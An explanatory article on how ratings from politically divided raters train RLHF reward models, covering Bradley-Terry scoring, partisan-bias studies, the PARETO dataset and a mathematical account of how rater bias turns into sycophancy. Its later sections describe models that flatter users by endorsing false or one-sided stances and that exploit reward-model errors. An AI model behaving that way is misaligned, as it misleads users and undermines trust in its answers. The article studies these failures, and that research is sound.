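# Aggregating feedback from politically divided raters when training reward models

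## How do human ratings train a reward model, and where can politics enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores how good an answer is, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

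When two raters compare answers about gun control or immigration, each may prefer the answer that suits their own political side, a habit known as partisan motivated reasoning. A developer who pools their choices must then interpret the disagreement, either directly or through a formula. Crowdsourced fact-checking has the same problem. Community Notes, the programme in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts, addresses it through bridging, which ranks notes by the approval they win from people who usually disagree with each other. Whether a similar method could work for reward models depends first on how a reward model acquires a political lean.

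### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model on example questions and answers, because a raw model just continues whatever text it receives. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training procedure others followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the third step.

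Typically, a rater reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties, and then kept only which answer won. As a result, a rater who found A slightly clearer and a rater who found B outrageous produce the same record. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be rated better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

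To get from wins to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their scores. So adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

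In a reward model the scores come from a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

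$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 points, and rises to 2.13 if the winner trails by 2. Training therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is strongest when the winner trails by the most.

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 60 choose A. The average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is A's score minus the other answer's. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A 90:10 split would give 2.20, and an even split would give zero. Real datasets seldom contain a hundred ratings of one pair, but the network generalizes across similar prompts and answers, so many separate choices that favour one kind of answer 60:40 have roughly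 the same effect.

The last step maximises the average score of the language model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart their answers are. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained only to maximize reward ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is weak, and even a lead of 0.41 can dominate what the model writes.

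### A divided pool and a noisy pool look the same

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that raters' choices reflect it with some noise, so it treats choices of the losing answer as noise. This is reasonable when raters judge which explanation of photosynthesis is clearer, but it can be badly wrong on political questions, as a comparison of two imaginary pools of raters shows.

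In the first pool, all 100 raters find A slightly better, and each would choose it about six times in ten. The second pool consists of two camps, groups of raters who tend to rate political content alike. Sixty raters from one camp choose A every time, and forty from the other choose B every time. Both pools produce a 60:40 split and a lead of 0.41 for A. That lead reflects a mild judgement shared by every rater in the first pool, but only the number of raters from each camp in the second. If the developer had recruited forty raters from the first camp and sixty from the second, A's lead would have been −0.41 for the same two answers.

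Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, made this point precise. They call anything that affects ratings but does not reach the reward model "hidden context", and the identity of the rater is their first example, because developers combine ratings anonymously. Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ in context $z$. The share of choices that go to $a$ over $b$ is then

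$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\big],$$

with ties counted as a half. If $z$ stands for the rater, the average runs over people who disagree. If $z$ stands for random error in one person's judgement, it runs over that person's good and bad moments. The reward model learns from $p(a,b)$ alone, and so it cannot separate the two. (The same authors prove that, with enough data, the fitted scores rank answers by their average rate of winning, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count.)

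In their example, which doesn't involve political parties, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. The customers all rate honestly and carefully, but most of them, perhaps 80%, come from well-off families and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. They rate answers about it below other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they depend on.

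An analyst could often have told the two pools apart from the raw data. If every rater judged the same pair twice, raters in the noisy pool would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, while those in the divided pool would always repeat it. More practically, in a divided pool a rater's choice on gun control helps predict the same rater's choice on taxes. Finding such patterns requires a record of who gave each rating, which the standard loss does not take as an input.

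It is hard to know how often developers examine disagreement between raters. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, so outsiders could not see whose values the pooled choices had put into them. Three years later, Lambert still considers it an open question whether developers treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal, and he knows of no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it.

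### Slant and sycophancy

A political lean in the reward model can cause two faults in the finished chatbot. Both could appear when a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

Slant means favouring one political side's positions, whoever is asking. A slanted model might give every user the same one-sided case for the rise, even users who have said they oppose it.

Sycophancy means endorsing the view a user signals when the evidence or sound judgement does not support it. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a model that she thinks a minimum wage rise would be ruinous, and the model replies that the evidence is settled and the rise would destroy a great many jobs. Another user says he campaigns for higher pay, and the model tells him that the evidence is settled and no jobs would be lost. At least one of these answers is false, and the model chose each to match the user's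 view. It would not be sycophantic to explain to the restaurant owner how the rise would affect her wage bill, since fitting an answer to someone's circumstances does not require agreeing with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a similar definition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and stress that a user's stance need not be explicit. A user can state a stance directly, as in "I believe climate change is a hoax", or imply it by asking why so-called experts lie about the climate. Their formal measure counts agreement only where the user's stance is false. This makes the measure unambiguous but excludes much of politics, where people disagree about values and there is no correct answer to check against.

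A single conversation often won't show whether a model is slanted or sycophantic. The campaigner who hears a glowing case for the rise could be talking to either kind. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the same question several times and change only what the asker reveals about their own views. Pooling the answers across users would hide sycophancy, because a model that flatters both sides equally would look neutral on average. A model can also have both faults, for instance if it argues hard for the rise to supporters but gives opponents an even-handed summary.

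### Author, rater and user

Which of the two faults a model can learn from the ratings depends on who fills three roles: the author writes the prompt, the rater judges the answers, and the user later talks to the finished model. These may be three different people. In author-coupled labelling, the author also rates the answers. In Anthropic's early interface, for example, the labeller held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies.

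Who writes the prompts matters because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, with no separate information about the rater. A prompt often contains clues to its author's politics, so if the rater wrote it, those clues also reveal the rater's politics.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 60% of the raters are on the left and 40% are on the right. Suppose they show self-agreement, a preference for answers that match their own beliefs, and each picks their own side's answer 80% of the time.

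- With author-coupled labelling, the left-leaning answer wins 80% of the time on prompts that reveal a left-wing author, which is a lead of 1.39 points. On prompts that reveal a right-wing author, the right-leaning answer has the same lead. The reward model learns to match the asker, and that is sycophancy.
- If the developer instead assigns raters to prompts at random, the left-leaning answer wins 56% of the time on every prompt, whoever wrote it. Its lead is 0.24 points throughout, which is slant, and a milder lesson.

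When one person asks the question and another rates the answer, raters' preference for answers that match their own views causes political slant instead of sycophancy, and that slant depends on who is in the rater pool. Separating the roles does not prevent another source of sycophancy, which the calculations leave out. Raters may reward an answer for agreeing with the person who asked, out of politeness or because they think it is good service, even if they hold the opposite view.

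Lambert asks whether the prompt's author should rate the replies at all, given the risk of sycophancy. He credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question and treats it as unresolved. Using a separate rater is difficult partly because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time from the reply the labeller chose, and cannot easily wait for someone else to rate every turn.

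Raters and users overlap most when a company learns from its own customers, because the person who clicks thumbs-up also wrote the prompt and will use the model again. OpenAI did this with its April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. It was also not specifically about politics.

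### Where human ratings still enter in 2026

Human choices now make up a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether the result is correct or the program passes its tests. For much of the rest, they use AI judges, sometimes with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Cost explains a good deal of this change. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, occasionally above ten, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

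Developers still use human ratings, though. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeats this in a July summary of Gemini's training data. OpenAI mentions in the system card for GPT-5.6 information that users and human trainers provide, which could include much besides ratings. The exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public.

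A program can check a sum but not whether an account of the minimum wage debate is fair, so judging political answers falls to human raters or an AI judge. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated data as the reverse. The description of human data needs care on contested questions, because some of the apparent noise may be two camps disagreeing consistently. Using an AI judge would replace that disagreement with one consistent opinion, including any political lean it has. Shapira and colleagues attribute bias in a checker-defined reward to someone specifying the checker badly, whereas they attribute bias in a reward learned from preferences to statistical patterns in the raters' preferences.

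## Do people with opposed politics rate the same AI answer differently?

The raters in the worked example above picked their own side's answer 80% of the time, but that number was only an illustration. Psychologists have measured this tendency in real people for decades, mostly using research summaries and policy proposals. Newer studies of fact-checking notes and AI answers give a better idea of how large the effect might be in a reward model's training data.

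### Partisan bias in experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, people judged information that either suited their politics or did not, and was otherwise as similar as the researchers could make it. In the classic case, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty fictitious studies of whether executions deter murder, with the same methods but different results. On average, participants thought the research was better when it supported their own view. Cohen (2003) told participants that either congressional Democrats or congressional Republicans strongly supported a welfare policy. Members of each party liked the same policy more when their own side backed it.

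Across the 51 experiments, the correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it was 0.245. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a gap too small to treat as a real difference. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the experiments, but its size ranged from near zero to 0.70, and Ditto and colleagues could not explain the variation by topic, type of participant or anything else they coded. Unpublished experiments had about half the effect of published ones (0.139 against 0.266), so the true average may be somewhat lower.

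A correlation of 0.245 corresponds to roughly a 64% chance that a random rating of friendly information is higher than a random rating of unfriendly information, assuming the ratings are bell-shaped. If raters chose between answers at that rate, the Bradley-Terry model would score their own side's answer nearly 0.6 points higher, compared with 1.39 points for the 80% rate in the example.

That conversion does not apply directly to AI answers. Ditto and colleagues excluded experiments where the two texts differed substantially, such as persuasive essays for opposite sides, because people might prefer one essay just for being better written. Two AI answers that argue opposite sides of gun control differ in the same way.

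### Disagreement without a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments often cannot show that people judge information by whether it pleases them. Switching the result of a study changes both whether readers like it and how well it fits their other beliefs. Party endorsements have the same problem, since someone who has agreed with a party for twenty years has some reason to expect to agree with it again. Druckman and McGrath (2019) similarly argued that people who only want to be accurate about climate change can still read the same evidence differently if they start with different beliefs or trust different sources.

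A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or shoddy, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a shoddy one is a coin toss. She would then expect a sound study to find deterrence with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the study does find deterrence, her estimate that it is sound becomes

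$$\Pr(\text{sound} \mid \text{finds deterrence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.60.$$

If it finds no deterrence, the same calculation gives 0.34. She therefore rates identical methods very differently depending on the result, even though she doesn't want either result to be true. A reader who is 80% sure that executions do not deter murder would show the reverse pattern, and together the two readers would look just like the participants in the 1979 experiment.

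Ditto and colleagues anticipated this objection. They included only experiments that asked people to judge the information itself, leaving out those that only measured general attitudes, such as support for the death penalty after reading a study. They also conceded that explanations based on prior beliefs are notoriously hard to rule out. The bias appears in the calculation above even though the reader is judging only the quality of the study.

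To separate motive from prior belief, an experimenter needs a situation where the two predict different behaviour. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes two ways to create such a situation, one of which is to use information that has a single correct interpretation. For example, Thaler (2024) asked people for a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, then sent them a message that the truth was above it or below it. Neither message should seem more trustworthy than the other, but participants put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although political information rarely comes in this form.

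Little and Nunnari's own experiments rely on the order of information. For a rational learner, two independent pieces of evidence about whether a proposal is good add up:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{final belief}) = \operatorname{logit}(\text{prior belief}) + \log l_{\text{endorsement}} + \log l_{\text{reason}}.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}$ turns a probability into log-odds, and each $l$ is how much more likely the evidence would be if the proposal were good than if it were bad. The sum is the same in either order. But a motivated partisan who already knows that her party backs the proposal can dismiss a reason against it as she reads, which is harder to do if she learns of the endorsement afterwards. An endorsement should therefore affect her more when it comes first.

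The researchers tested this on 1,500 Democrats and Republicans, using six real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Two results resembled those of older studies. Participants rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason. But endorsements had no more effect when participants saw them first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large difference.

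In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and told participants to argue for or against a proposal. Those told to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those told to argue against it. The difference was about 7% among participants who learned their position after reading the evidence and nearly 12% among those who learned it before. Knowing which side they would argue seems to have changed how people took in the evidence.

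People who rate AI answers are usually evaluating rather than arguing, so the null result from the first experiment might apply to them. But some of the proposals, such as ranked-choice voting in Colorado, probably stir up less feeling than abortion does. The order test also cannot detect a motive that shaped people's beliefs before they arrived. And with author-coupled labelling, a labeller who has just spent several turns disputing immigration with a chatbot may be closer to the participants who had to argue, though this is a guess because nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot.

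*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025), in the *British Journal of Political Science*, concludes that earlier research as a whole does not show that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

### Ratings of fact-checking notes

Partisan differences also appear outside the laboratory. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand studied early users of Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot that became Community Notes. They found that users' politics predicted their judgements far better than the content of the tweets or notes did. Users were more likely to write negative notes about political opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

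This is closer to rating AI answers, because the users judged whether a short text was helpful. But they chose which notes to judge, so if each side mostly sought out the other's worst notes, ratings would divide by party even if every low rating was fair.

People who look for an opponent's errors out of partisanship can still find real ones. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers looked at 57 of the tweets that users had flagged as misleading, and at least one checker agreed with the users in 86% of cases, though agreement from a single checker is a fairly low bar.

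### Ratings of AI answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced PARETO, a dataset for testing this question directly on AI answers. It covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each issue has ten questions that range from neutral to highly charged, nearly all taken from Reddit posts. The researchers generated eight answers of about 150 words to each question, for a total of 1,600.

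Five of the eight answers were the default responses of a GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama model, all of which now have newer versions. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph from each side. The researchers varied which side came first and removed formatting such as bold type, so that people would react to the content.

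The 7,434 participants were Americans from Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each received four issues at random. For each issue, they gave their own position and then read one question and one answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer. They rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer or the AI, such as "I approve of this AI response", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Stray and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree".

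The averages across all 20 issues were as follows.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

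Both sides rated arguments for their own position 0.27 higher than arguments against it, or about one step on the five-point scale. This self-agreement was equally strong on the left and the right, as in the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined. The average rating of an opposing argument was just below the midpoint, so on average people were closer to indifference than to outright rejection.

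The balanced answer did nearly as well with each side as that side's own argument, with a gap of 0.06. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the gap was 2% or less. On 60% of the issues, the balanced answer was also the best of the eight by the paper's rule, maximum equal approval. This rule considers only answers where neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling, and picks the one with the most even approval.

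These averages suggest that a developer who trained on approval scores from a mixed pool would not necessarily get a one-sided model. If a share $p$ of raters is on the liberal side, the liberal argument beats the balanced answer only when

$$0.75p + 0.47(1-p) > 0.69p + 0.68(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 78%. The threshold for conservatives is the same. With author-coupled labelling, though, the pool for a prompt that reveals a liberal author would be far above the threshold.

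A reward model trained on choices between answers could still favor one side, because choices don't record how strongly each rater felt. If every rater slightly preferred their own side's argument to the balanced answer, and a bare majority of raters were liberal, the liberal argument would win most comparisons, however much conservatives disliked it. The PARETO study cannot show how often this would happen, because no participant compared two answers to the same question.

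### Where balance fails

Balanced answers did worse than their average on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative argument. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, and Stray and colleagues attribute the drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Even so, on every issue at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best scores reached 0.70 for hate speech and school vouchers.

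Default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with the liberal side on average, though on a few issues, including school vouchers, most were more popular with the conservative side. Grok's averages for the two sides were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, partly because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. The liberal side liked its answers more on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side liked them more on deportation and transgender athletes.

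Participants' positions on issues did not always match their party. Stray and colleagues defined the sides by people's positions on each issue, so a Republican who favours higher taxes on the wealthy counts as liberal on that issue. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right divide. A developer who sorted raters by party alone would put many of them on the wrong side of a given issue.

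The study is also limited to American politics and questions about values, so it cannot show whether raters would approve of false statements that suited their side. Participants stated their own position immediately before reading the answer, which may have made them more conscious of it than an ordinary labeller would be. They also judged answers to questions that strangers had written. The 29,736 evaluations come to only about 19 per answer from both sides together, so the averages for a type of answer are much more reliable than the score of any particular answer.

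### Both parties can notice the same slant

Many Democrats judged AI answers to be left-leaning in a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which suggests that raters do not simply reward their own side. About 10,000 Americans compared pairs of AI answers and assessed their political slant, giving 180,126 judgements in total. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that the answers came from 24 models made by eight companies, in response to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

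One of the answers, from an Alibaba model, argued that the death penalty should end because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. A reader could notice these omissions without supporting the death penalty. Party affected how strong the slant seemed, but people from both parties were evidently responding to something in the text.

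This is compatible with the PARETO results, because people can notice a slant without disliking it. Liberals there rated GPT's default answers 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 they gave balanced ones, and some may well have noticed which way the defaults leaned. Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was biased against the participant's own view, so a liberal had no reason to report a slant to the left, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked which way an answer leaned. Asking labellers which answer is better is closer to asking which one they approve of than which way each one leans.

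When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance, people saw less bias in the answers and rated their quality higher. But Hall told Harrison that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased.

### What the ratings leave open about motive

People on opposite sides clearly rate the same political answers differently, by about one step on a five-step scale when the answer takes a side and hardly at all, on average, when it presents the case for both sides. The reason is much less certain, because neither the Birdwatch study nor the two studies of AI answers separated a wish to see one's side win from sincere beliefs about what is true.

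Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort PARETO participants' comments by the reasons they gave. When participants liked a one-sided answer, 36% of comments praised it for affirming the person's stance, compared with 10% for balanced answers. But 87% of the comments on those one-sided answers praised clarity or concision, and 26% praised accuracy. A motivated reader could sincerely believe that an agreeable answer was clearer and more accurate, so the comments are at best suggestive evidence of whether agreement affected the ratings.

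Self-agreement need not involve motivated reasoning. Someone who opposes the death penalty on moral grounds may approve of an answer that reflects her values without misjudging any evidence, and PARETO consists entirely of questions where values matter.

A labeller's motive makes no difference to the reward model's training, because the model receives the same choices in all these cases. The motive matters more to a developer who wants better ratings. A labeller who marks down an answer because she believes a claim in it is false might change her mind if she saw a good source, but a motivated labeller might dismiss the source too. If two labellers disagree about the morality of the death penalty, better evidence about deterrence may not change their ratings.

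## How does rater bias become a model that agrees with its user?

Honest raters, like partisan ones, can produce a model that flatters its users if their choices favour answers that match the stance in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues trace this effect through two stages: reward learning, which converts the raters' choices into scores, and optimization, which uses those scores to shape the model's behaviour. They analyse optimization first, taking the scores as given.

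### From scores to behaviour

Suppose a prompt $x$ signals a stance, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses that stance and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on false stances, where endorsement is an error. But the mathematics of this stage holds for any feature of an answer, including agreement with a political opinion that is neither true nor false.

With $\beta$ again the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, write $k = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one:

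$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}.$$

Optimization multiplies each answer's old probability by the weight $e^{k r_\theta}$, then divides by $Z_k$, the average weight, so that the probabilities still add up to one. The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of $A e^{k r_\theta}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z_k$. Subtracting the old rate leaves a covariance:

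$$\Pr_{\pi_k}(\text{agree}) - \Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A,\, e^{k r_\theta}\big)}{Z_k} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k}.$$

Here $p$ is the starting model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average weight of its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. Agreement on a prompt rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The model becomes more sycophantic overall if agreement rises on average across all false-stance prompts.

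Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correction. At $k=1$, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the rate rises to 41%. At $k=4$ it reaches 76%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 1.6% at $k=1$ and 7% at $k=4$. Optimization changes the rate less when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, and the factor $p(1-p)$ captures this.

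When optimization is weak, $e^{k r_\theta}$ is close to $1 + k r_\theta$, and the change in agreement is roughly

$$k\, p(1-p)\, \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \text{mean score of agreeing answers} - \text{mean score of the rest}.$$

Shapira and colleagues call $\Delta$ the mean reward gap. In the example above it is 0.5, which predicts a rise of 10.5 percentage points at $k=1$, close to the exact figure of 11.4.

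The mean gap can mislead when optimization is strong, because exponential weights favour exceptionally high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.75 higher on average. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 53% at $k=0.2$ but falls to about 25% at $k=1$, where the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections score better on average.

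Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. If a share $U$ of the model's answers score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With $N=16$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The change in agreement is $N \operatorname{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, so it again depends on whether answers that agree with the user are unusually common among the top-scoring ones.

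### From choices to scores

Optimization can only amplify a lean that the scores already contain. To find out where the lean comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer $y_1$ with a correcting answer $y_0$. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\Big[\operatorname{logit} \Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)\Big].$$

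If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, the log-odds for any pair equal the difference between the two scores. Over all mixed pairs, the log-odds average to $B$ and the score differences average to the mean reward gap $\Delta$, so $B = \Delta$. The raters' lean towards agreement therefore becomes a reward gap of the same size, and optimizing the model for this reward will make it agree more, at least when the optimization is weak.

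Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still get lower scores on average, because the average difference in score depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers win 70% of their comparisons, and the remaining fifth are so bad that they win only 2%. Agreeing answers then win 56% of the time overall, but their average log-odds, $B$, is about $0.8 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 3.89 \approx -0.10$, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

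The assumption of an exact fit is a problem for political ratings, because a pool of two camps usually violates the Bradley-Terry model even if each camp satisfies it. In a pool that is 70% left-wing, left-wing raters might score a left-wing, a balanced and a right-wing answer 4, 2 and 0, while right-wing raters score them 0, 2 and 4. The pool would then choose the left-wing answer over the balanced one 65% of the time, and the balanced one over the right-wing one equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of these two choices add, so the left-wing answer should beat the right-wing one 78% of the time. The pool would choose it only 69% of the time, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three rates.

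With a poor fit, $B$ and the mean gap can even have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that both the true and the fitted probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

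If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80% and the average error is 5 percentage points, any $B$ above 0.31 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. If they range from 5% to 95%, $B$ must be above 1.05 to guarantee this with the same error. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the questions raters feel most strongly about, which probably include much of politics.

The theorems also assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and perfect optimization. Real training only approximates these conditions, and a language model that exploits errors in its reward model could drift in ways the theorems do not predict. However, the argument is not specific to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the raters' own state, which can bias their choices whether or not an answer agrees with the user.

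### A test on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of mostly factual questions with a user's opinion added. In some, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user objected to the model's previous answer and asked, "Are you sure?"

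The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the language model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. One user asked whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guessed that it does. The agreeing answer supported this guess, while the correction explained that muscle cannot become fat.

The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better.

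The researchers next applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree or disagree. As $N$ grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and less common on the other prompts. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this compares only one pair of models.

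Some agreement between prediction and result was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. The more informative finding is that a gap measured on answers written to specification predicted what happened to another model's ordinary answers.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain because an instruction to support the user also changes an answer's tone, so the reward models may have favoured a confident, encouraging style rather than agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also lack a clear error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies' own reward models are often much larger than the three tested, and the questions were mostly about trivia and common misconceptions, with little on party politics.

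The experiment also starts from reward models that were already trained. It supports the link between scores and behaviour, but it did not measure $B$ in any group of raters, so it can't show that biased choices caused the gaps.

### Self-agreement and the wish to please

Raters could favour the answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's belief or because they want to please the user.

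The two motives have different political consequences. A left-wing rater with a strong self-agreement bias rewards agreement with left-wing users and penalizes agreement with right-wing users, while a rater who wants to please rewards agreement with both. Only a positive $B$ on both sides' prompts amounts to sycophancy. Balancing the topics does not remove it, since Shapira and colleagues point out that it can happen in a dataset that covers both sides of an issue.

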